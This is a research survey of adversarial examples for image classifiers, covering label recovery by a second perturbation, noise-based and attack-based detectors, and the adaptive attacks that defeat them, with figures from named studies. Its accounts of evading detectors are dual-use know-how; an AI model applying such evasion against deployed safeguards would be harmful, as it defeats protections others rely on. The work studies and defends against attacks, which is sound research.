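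The argument assumes that the image lies very close to the boundary of its original class, that every class except the original and the current one has a low logit, and that the model is linear. Morimoto and colleagues expect more failures as an image departs from these conditions. They add that the direction doesn't have to be exact, as long as it leads into the original class.

The second attacks tested were BIM, DeepFool and a version of FGSM that computes the gradient once and lengthens the step until the label changes. DeepFool moves the image toward the nearest class boundary, so it restores the right label only if the original class is on the other side of that boundary.

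### Recovery after seven attacks

Morimoto and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using seven different attacks as the first attack. Five were white-box. The other two were LocalSearch, a score-based attack that changes a few pixels at a time, and HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack. For each dataset and first attack, they collected 1,000 images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards. The table shows how often the original label came back when FGSM was the second attack.

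| First attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.9% | 99.2% | 92.6% |
| BIM | 99.9% | 100% | 99.1% |
| DeepFool | 97.8% | 100% | 99.9% |
| C&W | 100% | 100% | 99.4% |
| JSMA | 99.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| LocalSearch | 93.8% | 91.1% | 98.1% |
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |

The choice of second attack hardly mattered. BIM and DeepFool gave rates within one percentage point of these, except that DeepFool recovered the right label for only 94.4% of the MNIST images first perturbed with DeepFool. Across all combinations, the rates ranged from 91.1% to 100%.

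Other repairs did worse. An earlier method by Kao and colleagues, which alters the parts of the image that the classifier relied on most, recovered 58.1% of FGSM images and 93.6% of C&W images on CIFAR-10. Blurring the whole image recovered about 28% of each. These figures come from Kao and colleagues' tests, which used different images and separately trained classifiers, but those differences are unlikely to explain the larger gaps.

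Morimoto and colleagues also took a majority vote over 25 noisy copies of each image. At the best noise level they tried on CIFAR-10, the vote recovered 82% of C&W images but only 17% of LocalSearch images. With noise ten times as strong, it recovered about 15% of the images from each white-box attack. Strong noise moved the images out of the wrong class, but mostly into classes other than the original.

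The directions of the second perturbations only partly support the reversal argument. Morimoto and colleagues measured the cosine between each second perturbation and the reverse of the first, which is 1 if the image moves straight back and 0 if it moves at a right angle. With DeepFool as the second attack on CIFAR-10, the average was 0.978 for C&W images, 0.149 for JSMA images and 0.008 for LocalSearch images. The second attack still restored the right label for 99.4% of the JSMA images and 91.3% of the LocalSearch images.

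A second perturbation can restore an image's original label without reversing the first. JSMA and LocalSearch change a few pixels by a lot, which is an indirect way to reach the boundary. But if the image ends up just across the boundary from its original class, the smallest change that takes it out of the wrong class returns it to the original one.

### How close these images were to the boundary

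The test images were extremely close to the boundary. On CIFAR-10, the first perturbation of C&W images had an average L2 length of 0.157, and BIM needed only 0.0005 to restore their labels. For LocalSearch images, the first perturbation was 5.8 and BIM needed an average of only 0.03, although Morimoto and colleagues had expected these images to lie relatively far from the boundary.

A further CIFAR-10 test lowered the limit on the second FGSM perturbation to 0.001 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is about a quarter of one intensity step in an image file. Recovery stayed above 98% for every first attack except LocalSearch, for which it fell to 76.2%. Saving an image as an ordinary file can change each value by up to half a step, so rounding alone might have undone some of these attacks.

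This closeness probably explains a large disagreement with Worzyk and Kramer, who restored the original label to fewer than 1% of BIM images on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Morimoto and colleagues made their adversarial images with the default settings of Foolbox, a library of attacks whose FGSM gradually increases the perturbation until the classifier mislabels the image. The library's documentation page *Gradient-based attacks* shows that its BIM runs a binary search by default for a smaller perturbation that still succeeds. At the listed step size of 0.05, a single BIM step could change a CIFAR-10 image by about 2.8 in the L2 norm. Morimoto and colleagues measured an average BIM perturbation of 0.27, so the search must have made the perturbations much smaller.

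Worzyk and Kramer used another library, Cleverhans, and made only FGSM stop at the first success, so their BIM images could end up well inside the wrong class. The near-perfect recovery rates of Morimoto and colleagues are good evidence about images just past the boundary, but little evidence about images from an attack that uses its full budget.

### Wrong labels that the classifier had ranked low

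An untargeted first attack usually moves an image into a class that was already a close rival. A targeted attack can choose a less likely class, which weakens the assumption that only two classes matter. Morimoto and colleagues tested this by targeting the classes that the classifier ranked second to fifth for the natural image, then applying an untargeted second attack. The table shows recovery on ImageNet with FGSM as the second attack.

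| First attack | Second-ranked target | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 91.7% | 39.0% | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| BIM | 99.7% | 95.2% | 91.5% | 89.1% |
| C&W | 97.2% | 89.1% | 84.9% | 83.3% |
| JSMA | 99.7% | 91.4% | 87.7% | 85.2% |
| HopSkipJump | 72.8% | 60.2% | 56.5% | 51.7% |

Recovery was also lower for lower-ranked targets on the smaller datasets. For fifth-ranked targets, recovery was 12.2% for FGSM images on CIFAR-10, barely above the 11.1% expected from guessing among the nine other classes. For the other four attacks, it was between 77% and 88%.

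Part of the decline occurs because a targeted attack must raise its target class above every class ranked higher. If the target is ranked fifth, the attack must raise it above the original class and the three in between. Even the closest image that meets this condition may have several classes almost tied for first place, and a small further perturbation can then put any of them first.

FGSM does worst because it picks one direction at the start and moves the image along it until the classifier ranks the target class first. On ImageNet, the average L2 length of its perturbations rose from 2.4 for second-ranked targets to 23.6 for fifth-ranked ones, while BIM's rose only from 0.23 to 0.33. A long straight path can pass through several other classes and enter the target class at a place that doesn't border the original class. HopSkipJump's ImageNet perturbations were even longer, averaging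 between 40 and 53.

Morimoto and colleagues plotted two cases in which a second attack failed to restore an FGSM image's original label. They used t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a plane while trying to keep near neighbours together. In one plot, a third class lay between the wrong class and the original, and the image moved into that third class. In the other, the original class was nearby, but the second attack moved the image in the wrong direction. Because t-SNE distorts distances, the plots are only weak evidence for these explanations.

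A defender can also aim the second attack at every class in turn. Worzyk and colleagues did this with recordings of ten spoken words, because the available speech attacks all required a target. They attacked each adversarial recording ten times towards each word, and a trained classifier guessed the original word from the size of each change. The guesses tended to agree when the second attack targeted the original word, and were close to random otherwise. A majority vote recovered the original word for 67.6% of the recordings. Morimoto and colleagues recovered at least 97.9% in their own speech test, though with a different network and different first attacks.

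### What happens to a clean image

The method of Morimoto and colleagues has no way to check whether a label is correct and stop if it is. On a clean image that the classifier has labelled correctly, it is an ordinary untargeted attack, and any success produces a wrong label. The recovery rates above don't include these errors because every test image was adversarial. The method therefore depends on a detector to determine when it should run.

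Morimoto and colleagues combined it with the detector of Zhao and colleagues, which flags images that change label after unusually few iterations of an attack. The table shows results for clean images and for adversarial images, the latter averaged over four attacks (FGSM, BIM, JSMA and C&W). The repairs were made with FGSM. One of the detectors uses Boundary Attack, a decision-based attack.

| Dataset | Attack used by the detector | Adversarial images detected | Adversarial images with the right label after repair | Clean images with the right label |
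|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | BIM | 99.9% | 97.8% | 86.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | BIM | 94.0% | 88.7% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary Attack | 77.5% | 74.1% | 96.4% |
| ImageNet | BIM | 99.3% | 98.0% | 87.6% |

The researchers conclude that the repair step doesn't reduce the detector's performance, and the averages mostly support this, since the system repaired nearly every image it detected. But the repair step changes what happens after a false alarm. A detector alone can reject a clean stop sign and leave the decision to another part of the car, whereas the repair step gives the car a wrong label for a sign that nobody altered.

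As with detection alone, the benefit depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that, without the system, the classifier would mislabel every adversarial image and no clean one. If 1% of images were adversarial, the system with the BIM detector on CIFAR-10 would mislabel about 15 clean images for each adversarial image it corrected. It would reduce the total number of errors only if more than about 13% of images were adversarial. With Boundary Attack, which raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks, the threshold is about 5%.

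The result for FGSM images on CIFAR-10 was also weaker than the averages. The BIM detector caught 81.2% of these images, but only 63.2% of all the FGSM images ended up with the right label. The second attack therefore repaired about 78% of the images passed to it, compared with 99.2% in the earlier test. This experiment followed Zhao and colleagues' setup and used different classifiers, so the earlier rate doesn't hold for every way of running FGSM.

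In *Detecting and Recovering Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2022) trained a network to estimate the perturbation and subtract it, rather than push the image out of its current class. They also trained the network to find almost no perturbation in clean images. On CIFAR-10, attacks reduced one classifier's accuracy from 67.3% to 19.4%, and subtraction raised it to 67.6%. In five other combinations of classifier and dataset, accuracy after recovery remained 8 to 16 percentage points below its original level. Unlike a second attack, this method needs adversarial images for training, and the researchers tested recovery on the same three attacks they had used in training.

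### Guessing the original class from the wrong label

The wrong label alone contains some information about the original class. Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022), in *On the Reversibility of Adversarial Attacks*, used records of past attacks to guess where an adversarial image had started, without perturbing it again. For each wrong label j, they estimated the probability of every original class k as

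P(k | j) = (1/D + Σₓ pₖ(x)) / (1 + nⱼ)

D is the number of classes, and nⱼ is the number of past images that the same attack moved into class j. The sum runs over the natural versions x of those images, and pₖ(x) is the classifier's output for class k on x. If no past image received label j, every class gets probability 1/D.

On MNIST, the most probable class matched the original for 40.2% of untargeted FGSM images, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Li and colleagues then used Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They estimated the probabilities on half of 36,500 images and tested them on the other half. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 classifier, where random guessing would be right about 0.3% of the time. In the table, the original class is the label the classifier gave before the attack, which was correct for only 54% of images.

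| First attack | Most probable class is the original | Original among the five most probable |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random target | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| FGSM, least likely class as target | 6.0% | 18.2% |
| FGSM, untargeted | 16.3% | 37.7% |
| DeepFool | 18.7% | 44.5% |

A randomly chosen target gives no information about the original class, but the wrong label from an untargeted attack gives some, because such attacks tend to move images into the same few competing classes. DeepFool's wrong label was the class ranked second for the natural image 65.8% of the time, and one of those ranked second to fifth 92.1% of the time. For untargeted FGSM, the figures were 41.1% and 73.9%.

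The original class is still hard to guess because several classes can share a nearest neighbouring class. Pictures of bagels and of tyres might both be easiest to misclassify as "doughnut", so that label alone wouldn't show the original class. A second attack can also use the image's position, which may be close to "bagel" and far from "tyre". This probably helps explain why Morimoto and colleagues recovered so many more labels, although the two studies used different datasets and classifiers.

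An attacker can make the original class harder to guess by requiring higher confidence in the wrong class. When Li and colleagues required untargeted FGSM to reach 90% confidence against another network, AlexNet, the share of correct first guesses fell from 15.8% to 8.3%. They think the attack often can't reach such high confidence in the wrong class it would usually produce, so it ends in a different one.

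### Which classes border each other

Adversarial images also tend to be given closely related labels when they fool a network other than the one they were made for. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) studied 289,244 adversarial images that transferred between seven networks. They report that about 71% received a label from the top five classes predicted for the natural image, although a count elsewhere in the paper works out to nearly 75%. The correct class was one of those five, so most of the images received one of the other four, out of 999 possible wrong classes.

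The perturbations were large, with a PGD budget of 38/255 and a C&W confidence parameter of κ = 20, but the new label was usually for a similar class. When the original picture showed a canine, such as a dog, the new label was another canine 84.6% of the time. Canines make up 130 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a random wrong label would be another canine about 13% of the time. For birds the figure was 71.4%, compared with about 6% for random labels. Ozbulak and colleagues question whether confusing two brown dog breeds should count as a successful attack in the same way as misreading a road sign.

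Together, these results suggest that the area around a natural image contains borders with a small group of classes, mostly ones the classifier already ranked highly for that image. Morimoto and colleagues' targeted tests suggest that the original class often borders other classes besides the second-ranked one. With BIM, C&W and JSMA on ImageNet, more than 80% of images moved into the fifth-ranked class returned directly to the original class when the second attack pushed them out. If other classes usually lay between the two, most of those images should have landed in one of those classes instead.

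## Whether detection and repair survive an attacker who expects them

Most of the detection and recovery rates so far were measured against attackers who didn't know that a second perturbation would follow. An attacker who does know can change the first perturbation. Researchers therefore test defences with adaptive attacks, which they design knowing how the defence works. If fragility were an intrinsic property of adversarial images, this knowledge would hardly help, because no easy change to the attack could remove the fragility.

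In the straight-boundary example, the natural image lies 1.5 from the boundary. An attacker who moves it by 3, twice the minimum, leaves it 1.5 past the boundary. Counting attack steps or testing with noise would then give the same result for both images. Evading detection this way requires an extra 1.5 of perturbation, so one way to judge a detector is by how much it increases the perturbation an attacker needs.

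### Ten detectors and the cost of evading them

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know there is a detector. The second knows everything about it, including its parameters. The third knows how the defender trained it, but has to train a copy on different data, attack the copy and rely on the attack also working against the original.

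Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even against the unaware attacker, when the C&W attack replaced weaker ones. The fully informed attacker got past all ten. The table shows how much five of the detectors increased the average L2 size of a successful perturbation.

| What the detector examines | Dataset | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
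| The image, with "adversarial" as an extra class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| The image, with a separate network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Inner layers of the classifier | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Similarity to training images in the last hidden layer | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Variation when random units are off (dropout) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

Some apparent signs of an attack were artifacts of the dataset. One detector looked for unusual values in an image's least important statistical components, which on MNIST mostly describe the border of the picture. C&W images have slightly brighter borders than natural digits, whose borders are black. On CIFAR-10, which has no such borders, the difference disappeared. The similarity measure in the fourth row also failed on CIFAR-10, because 80% of the adversarial images scored as more typical of their class than the natural images they came from.

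Of the ten detectors, the dropout detector and one based on blurring most resemble a second perturbation. The dropout detector perturbs the network instead of the image. It switches off random units and checks whether the output changes. It caught 95% of C&W images on CIFAR-10 when the attacker was unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner first designed an attack to evade it, it still caught 60% of the images, but only because they had chosen an objective that was hard to optimise. With a better objective, they succeeded 98% of the time.

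Evading the dropout defence on CIFAR-10 required a perturbation about five times the usual size, though people still couldn't see it. The attacker can't predict which units dropout will turn off, so the image has to fool many versions of the network at once. Carlini and Wagner compare this to making an image that transfers to an unknown network. They considered dropout the only one of the ten defences they hadn't completely broken.

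The blurring detector replaces each pixel with the average of a 3-by-3 square. On MNIST, this removed the wrong label from 80% of C&W images made with κ = 0, because the attacker had optimised them for a network without the blur. An attacker who didn't account for the blur needed a perturbation three times as large to survive it, but one who treated the blur as the network's first layer needed no increase.

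Carlini and Wagner concluded that researchers knew of no intrinsic property that separates adversarial images from natural ones. A high detection rate against standard attacks is therefore weak evidence that a detector has found such a property. One may still exist, and none of the ten detectors ran a second attack.

### The recovery window

In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) compared six ways of perturbing an image before classifying it. Three add random noise with a Gaussian, uniform or Laplace distribution. The others compress the image by dropping its fine detail (frequency compression), using fewer colour values, or rebuilding it from its dominant components (singular value decomposition, or SVD).

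PGD and C&W attacks, tuned to keep the perturbations as small as possible, first reduced the accuracy of undefended networks to zero. Each of the six methods, at its best strength, restored accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, compared with 93.6% and 76.1% on natural images. At their best strengths, all six also moved the image by about the same L2 distance. The size of the change evidently mattered more than the kind of change.

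To see when recovery works, Dziedzic and Krishnan added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to a C&W image and classified it 100 times at each level. With very little noise, the network still gave the wrong label. With more noise, it usually gave the original label, but at the highest levels it gave unrelated labels because the noise obscured the picture. Dziedzic and Krishnan call the middle range the recovery window.

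The window narrowed as the first perturbation grew, and eventually closed. A defender needs more noise to dislodge an image that lies deeper in the wrong class, but too much noise makes the classifier inaccurate. On natural CIFAR-10 images, uniform noise of up to 0.03 per pixel value left accuracy at 92.6%, while noise of up to 0.1 reduced it to 70.7%. In the straight-boundary example, the fixed-budget image lies 2.5 past the boundary. Noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 in every coordinate would bring it back only about 16% of the time, and would destroy a picture whose values run from 0 to 1.

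An attacker can defeat a defence without knowing which one is in use. Dziedzic and Krishnan made adversarial CIFAR-10 images against each of the six defences, using only one adaptive step, and tested them on all six. The table shows each defence's accuracy on these images, compared with a baseline of 91% to 93%.

| Images made against | Frequency | Colour depth | SVD | Gaussian | Uniform | Laplace |
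|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency compression | 0% | 81% | 83% | 81% | 80% | 79% |
| Colour-depth reduction | 4% | 1% | 44% | 47% | 60% | 62% |
| SVD compression | 2% | 48% | 1% | 47% | 63% | 66% |
| Gaussian noise | 4% | 49% | 45% | 52% | 62% | 60% |
| Uniform noise | 3% | 30% | 31% | 30% | 48% | 52% |
| Laplace noise | 3% | 23% | 25% | 24% | 39% | 47% |

Each of the three compression methods was weakest against images made to defeat it, but images made against Laplace noise defeated all three kinds of noise most often, including Gaussian noise. With unlimited adaptive steps, the attack could reduce accuracy to zero.

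Images made against frequency compression had little effect on the other defences. On ImageNet, images made against SVD compression also transferred poorly to every defence except frequency compression. This is probably because compression always discards the same kind of information, so an attacker can put the perturbation into what remains and still stop close to the decision boundary. Random noise disturbs every direction, so the attacker has to move the image further past the boundary.

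Dziedzic and Krishnan also looked for the mathematical source of the instability. If f is the classifier's output for one class, a small change e to the image x changes it by approximately

f(x + e) − f(x) ≈ eᵀ∇f(x) + ½ eᵀHe

where H is the Hessian. Large gradients and large eigenvalues of H therefore allow a small change to have a large effect. The largest eigenvalue was on average about ten times as high for adversarial images as for natural ones. The gradients of the loss differed too. For 99% of natural images, the smallest of the ten classes' gradients belonged to the predicted class, but this held for only 1% of C&W images made with default settings.

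These differences were clearest when the first perturbation was small. Part of the gradient result follows from the loss function. The loss gradient for a class nearly vanishes when the softmax assigns that class almost all the probability, as it does for most natural images, but not when two classes are almost tied. Dziedzic and Krishnan attribute the instability to the optimisation that produces the adversarial images, which supports the view that the fragility is a property of the attack.

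### A test based on the direction of change

PGD images often keep their wrong label under noise, but noise can still change their logits in a revealing way. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, built a detector on this. If y is the label that the classifier gives and z is another class, they measure how far noise η moves z towards overtaking y:

g(y, z) = E over η of [ (Z_z(x + η) − Z_y(x + η)) − (Z_z(x) − Z_y(x)) ]

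The detector compares this number with its usual value and spread for natural images of class y, and flags the image if the number is unusually high for any class z. The class with the most unusually high number is also a guess at the original label, so the same measurement can be used for repair.

The detector caught between 93.8% and 99.1% of adversarial images on three CIFAR-10 networks when the PGD attacks were not designed to evade it. It wrongly flagged at most 1.4% of natural images on those networks. On ImageNet, it caught more than 99% of adversarial images from such attacks. After repair, the best CIFAR-10 network labelled 92.7% of the attacked images correctly.

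Roth and colleagues measured the distance to a boundary with a refined version of DeepFool. It averaged 0.37 for adversarial images and 0.27 for natural ones, so closeness to a boundary doesn't explain these results. They suggest that an adversarial image sits in a narrow cone surrounded by its original class, so noise tends to push the logits back towards that class. Noise raised the original class's probability but usually not enough to put it first, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding that noise restored none of PGD's images.

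Roth and colleagues also tested their method against an attacker who expected it and optimised each image to keep its wrong label on average over 100 noisy copies. The detection rate fell to between 71.4% and 81.3%, with false alarms on 2.8% to 4.5% of natural images. Accuracy after repair fell to about 56% on all three networks. These figures seemed to show that much of the signal would survive such an attacker.

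### Two demands meant to conflict

A detector that looks only for fragile images invites the attacker to go deeper. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, tried to close off this escape by checking for images that are too deep as well as for images that are too shallow. Their detector accepts an image only if it meets two conditions:

- Gaussian noise doesn't change the classifier's softmax outputs much.
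- A gradient attack on the image succeeds within a limited number of steps, both towards a chosen class and towards any other class.

The second condition is the reverse of the one in Attack as Defense, where Zhao and colleagues flagged images that changed label too quickly. Yu and colleagues argue that natural images in high-dimensional spaces lie close to many boundaries, but that few directions lead to one quickly. A gradient attack finds such a direction easily, but random noise rarely does. They expected an adversarial image that resists noise to be too far from a boundary for the attack to change its label within the step limit.

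This conflict appeared in their own informed attack on ImageNet. The attacker tried to satisfy every condition at once, using three learning rates, which set the step size. The table shows the share of PGD images caught when each test falsely flags 20% of natural images. The step count is for attacks towards a chosen class.

| Learning rate | Caught by noise test | Caught by step count | Caught by full detector |
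|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

As the images became better at passing the noise test, the step count caught more of them. An earlier detector, Feature Squeezing, caught almost none of the images made to evade it. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.1, about three times the usual limit of 8/255.

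But 49% detection with 20% false alarms is too weak for most uses. If the detector may flag only 10% of natural images, its worst detection rate on ImageNet falls to 26.4%. It did even worse on CIFAR-10. Yu and colleagues advise against using it on that dataset because the networks tolerate less noise and natural images lie farther from the boundaries. Checking a natural image also took about five seconds, because the detector has to run attacks on it.

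The two conditions may also conflict less than Yu and colleagues hoped. Most natural images meet both, or the detector would be useless, so an attacker needs an adversarial image about as far from the boundary as natural images are. In the straight-boundary example, that is the image 1.5 past the boundary, which is safe from mild noise and no harder to attack than the natural one.

### What a second evaluation found

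In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-evaluated both detectors and eleven other defences from leading conferences. They circumvented all thirteen, even though nearly all had already undergone adaptive testing. Only about a third of defences had been tested this way in 2018, and almost none in 2017.

Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the test by Roth and colleagues detects ordinary attacks for opposite reasons. C&W images lie unusually close to a decision boundary, while PGD images are assigned to the wrong class with unusually high confidence. Roth and colleagues had tried an informed attack that made PGD images more resistant to noise but left the classifier's confidence abnormally high. Tramèr and colleagues instead looked for adversarial images whose logits matched those of a natural image from another class.

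This change alone reduced detection to 17% on the network where Roth and colleagues had reported 71.4%, within the same budget of 8/255. A version of the detector with ten sources of noise caught only 10%. When the attack also averaged over the noise, detection fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector flags natural images. Another group had independently published a very similar attack.

Tramèr and colleagues report circumventing the detector of Yu and colleagues, among other defences. They thought the original informed attack was too complicated to work well because its four goals could interfere with one another. Their own attack first finds an image deep in the wrong class, then moves it back towards the boundary, looking for a position that meets both conditions.

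Tramèr and colleagues also found a flaw in how the detector counts steps. Standard PGD for the L-infinity norm uses only the sign of the gradient, so every step has the same size. The detector's code used the raw gradient, whose length can vary by several orders of magnitude, so the number of steps was a poor measure of distance. They think the detector would probably have worked better with standard steps, which makes its failure stronger evidence against this implementation than against the underlying idea.

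Re-evaluation did not always reduce robust accuracy to zero. One of the thirteen defences used adversarially trained detectors. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the stronger attack reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% for one version of this defence and from 55% to 37% for the other. Tramèr and colleagues also left open how well the noise test of Roth and colleagues would work on an adversarially trained classifier, where it is hard to match the logits of another class with a small perturbation.

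### What a fair test requires

The two re-evaluations suggest a standard for judging claims about fragility. Carlini and Wagner ask researchers to use strong iterative attacks, to include an attacker who knows the whole defence, and to test on more than MNIST. They also ask researchers to report both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, preferably giving the detection rate at 1% false alarms, and to publish their code, which was missing for seven of the ten detectors they tested.

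Tramèr and colleagues add that the attack's objective should improve only when the image gets closer to fooling both the classifier and the detector. They also recommend accounting for all the randomness in the defence, and choosing a simple attack on the part that matters over a complicated attack on everything. They conclude that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. A defence that survives a standard set of attacks may therefore still fail against an attacker who studies it.

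### Whether a larger perturbation is a gain in itself

Yu and colleagues argue that their detector "raises the bar", without claiming that it is impervious. A defence that made every attack visibly larger would be worth having. On MNIST, the similarity and dropout detectors in Carlini and Wagner's study came close, because evading them required perturbations that people could begin to notice.

The attacker has more room on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack reached the easiest wrong class with an average change of just over 2/255. If the boundary were flat, doubling that change would put the image as far past the boundary as the original was from it. The doubled change is still less than 5/255, well inside the usual budget of 8/255. Within that budget, Tramèr and colleagues reduced the detection rate of Roth and colleagues' test to zero.

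To measure the gain, researchers would have to find, for each image, the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier alone and the smallest that also gets past the detector at a stated false-alarm rate. The ratio of the second to the first is how much larger the perturbation must be to evade the detector too. Neither test of the two 2019 detectors gives this ratio, because both used a fixed perturbation budget and measured how many images were caught within it. Zhao and colleagues came closer when they raised κ on MNIST, because they measured both how much the perturbation grew and how much extra work the second attack took.

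Defences should also be compared with an ordinary undefended network. One defence in the 2017 study discarded all but 25 of an image's principal components, which made a simple network nearly three times as hard to attack. But a convolutional network with no defence was even harder to attack and more accurate. Keeping a detector's parameters secret may not add much protection. Against the dropout defence on MNIST, an attacker who didn't know the parameters reached the same 98% success rate as one who did, with a perturbation only 15% larger.

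### Detectors and repairs from 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors vary in how they treat attackers who expect them. *FeatureLens* (2025) classifies images by 51 measurements of their frequencies, gradients, edges and textures, and reports tests on FGSM, PGD and C&W. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a detector for models that handle both images and text. The paper sets the detector's threshold for a 2% false-alarm rate and tests whether detection carries over to new datasets and attacks.

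Tests on new attacks show whether a detector has learned more than the patterns of one attack. These tests can't replace adaptive ones, because standard PGD and C&W attacks don't try to avoid detection. The results described earlier for Li and colleagues' occlusion detector and the rectification rates of Morimoto and colleagues also come from standard attacks.

Two other papers went further by testing their detectors against attackers who know about them. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains its detector on PGD images and also tests it on four other attacks. *GraphRectify* (2026), which adapts a detector built for one network to work on another, uses attacks that aim to fool the classifier and the detector together. Testing against informed attackers is the right approach, but Roth and colleagues had done it too, so the test's value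 depends on how good the attack is.

A mathematical guarantee removes this dependence on the attacker's skill. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) gives one for 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the image does. On these networks, its detector provably rejects every successful adversarial image whose perturbation has an L2 norm of at most ε. Such a perturbation can't move an image more than ε past a decision boundary, so a detector that rejects every image without a guaranteed margin above ε will catch the adversarial image, however the attacker made it.

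The same rule also rejects any unattacked natural image whose label an attack of size ε could change, because that image already lies within ε of a boundary. False alarms therefore rise as ε grows, as the paper reports.

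## What second perturbations show about the shape of decision boundaries

An adversarial image might lie in a small pocket of the wrong class surrounded by the right class, or in a broad region of the wrong class that passes close to many natural images. A small random change would usually move an image out of a pocket but rarely out of a broad region. Researchers have tried to find out which description is more accurate by adding noise, measuring how decision boundaries curve, and tracing paths between images.

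### Noise as a probe

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, used three classifiers: a logistic regression and a convolutional network for MNIST digits, and OverFeat, a network trained on ImageNet. For each classifier, they made 125 adversarial images with a targeted attack that looks for the smallest distortion. They then added Gaussian noise to each adversarial image and to the natural image it came from. They classified 100 noisy copies at each noise level, with the noise variance ranging from 1/32 to 32 times the variance of the distortion.

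Tabacof and Valle found that moving adversarial images completely out of the wrong class took noise considerably stronger than the distortion that had put them there, especially on ImageNet. Natural images were much more stable than the adversarial ones. They concluded that many adversarial images occupy relatively dense regions rather than isolated points. They thought this helps explain why adversarial images transfer between classifiers, since a classifier with a slightly different boundary would still misclassify most of such a region.

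The comparison with the distortion's size is weaker evidence than it seems because, as in the straight-boundary example, very little of the noise points towards the boundary. An OverFeat input has 146,523 values, so noise as long as the distortion typically moves an image only 1/383 of that length in any given direction. Even the strongest noise typically moves it only about 1.5% of the distortion's length. An image 5% of that length past a flat boundary would therefore keep its wrong label almost every time. The experiment is evidence against pockets much smaller than the noise, but an image in a shallow layer just past a long boundary could give the same result.

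They also found that in almost every ImageNet experiment where the noise was about as strong as the distortion, either all 100 noisy copies kept their label or all of them changed it. This result is harder to explain with a flat boundary.

### What a flat boundary allows

Let g be the original class's logit minus the wrong class's logit. At an adversarial image x, g is negative. If the boundary between the two classes is flat and g is linear, noise η changes it to

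g(x + η) = g(x) + w · η

and the original class can win only if w · η is larger than the wrong class's lead. Symmetric noise is as likely to be −η as η, and the two can't both move the image back across the boundary. The original label therefore returns at most half the time. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and an image at depth m past the boundary, the chance is that of a normal variable exceeding m/σ standard deviations. It approaches one half only when m is much smaller than σ.

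Additional classes don't raise this limit. The original label returns only if its class scores higher than every other class, including the wrong one that currently scores highest, and it outscores that one at most half the time.

In the comparison of nine attacks by Wu and colleagues, noise restored the original class of about 89% of the images that FAB had made the network mislabel. An image with a flat boundary nearby would have at most an even chance of recovery. If a share s of the images had such a chance and all the others were certain to recover, the overall rate would be at most 1 − s/2, so s can be no more than 22%. For the remaining 78% or more, the original class must fill more than half of the surroundings at the scale of the noise, so the boundary must curve around the wrong class.

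Tabacof and Valle's logistic regression is a useful comparison because its boundaries are flat. Under strong noise, its adversarial images kept the wrong label more often than the convolutional network's did. This fits the idea that only the convolutional network's boundaries bend around the wrong class, although the two classifiers also differ in other ways.

### How a slight bend can have a large effect

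The second-order approximation that Dziedzic and Krishnan used also shows how much bending the noise result requires. Applied to g, it splits the effect of small noise into a gradient term, ∇g · η, and a curvature term, ½ ηᵀHη, where H is the Hessian of g. Suppose the noise in each pixel value is independent, with mean zero and variance σ². The first term then averages zero. In the second term, products of different coordinates also average zero, while the square of each coordinate averages σ². Only the diagonal of H remains, and its sum is the trace:

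E[g(x + η) − g(x)] ≈ ½ σ² tr(H)

If the trace is positive, noise moves the logits towards the original class on average. The first term scatters individual copies around this average with a standard deviation of σ‖∇g‖. For an image on the boundary to recover 89% of the time, the average shift must be about 1.2 times this standard deviation, assuming the curvature is spread over enough directions that the second term varies little. A steeper gradient, such as Dziedzic and Krishnan measured near adversarial images, requires a larger trace for the same recovery rate.

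The bend can be gentle. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the boundary can curve in 3,071 directions. If the noise is uniform within 8/255 of each value, σ is about 0.018 and the noise has a total length of about 1. Ignoring curvature across the boundary, the required average curvature is about 0.044, the curvature of a sphere with a radius of about 23. Such a surface is almost flat over a distance of 1, but nearly all of the noise runs sideways along it. A sideways step of 1 from the sphere ends about 0.022 outside it, which is more than the 0.018 by which the noise typically moves the image towards or away from the boundary.

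Noise would restore most labels if the wrong class were a thin wedge or a small pocket, but it could also do so if the wrong class were a large region whose edge curves slightly in thousands of directions at once.

This would also explain the all-or-nothing results on ImageNet, because when the average shift is much larger than the scatter, nearly every noisy copy ends up on the same side of the boundary. It also fits Roth and colleagues' observation that noise moves the logits of PGD images towards the original class without usually changing the label. Those images lie too deep in the wrong class for the shift to bring them back.

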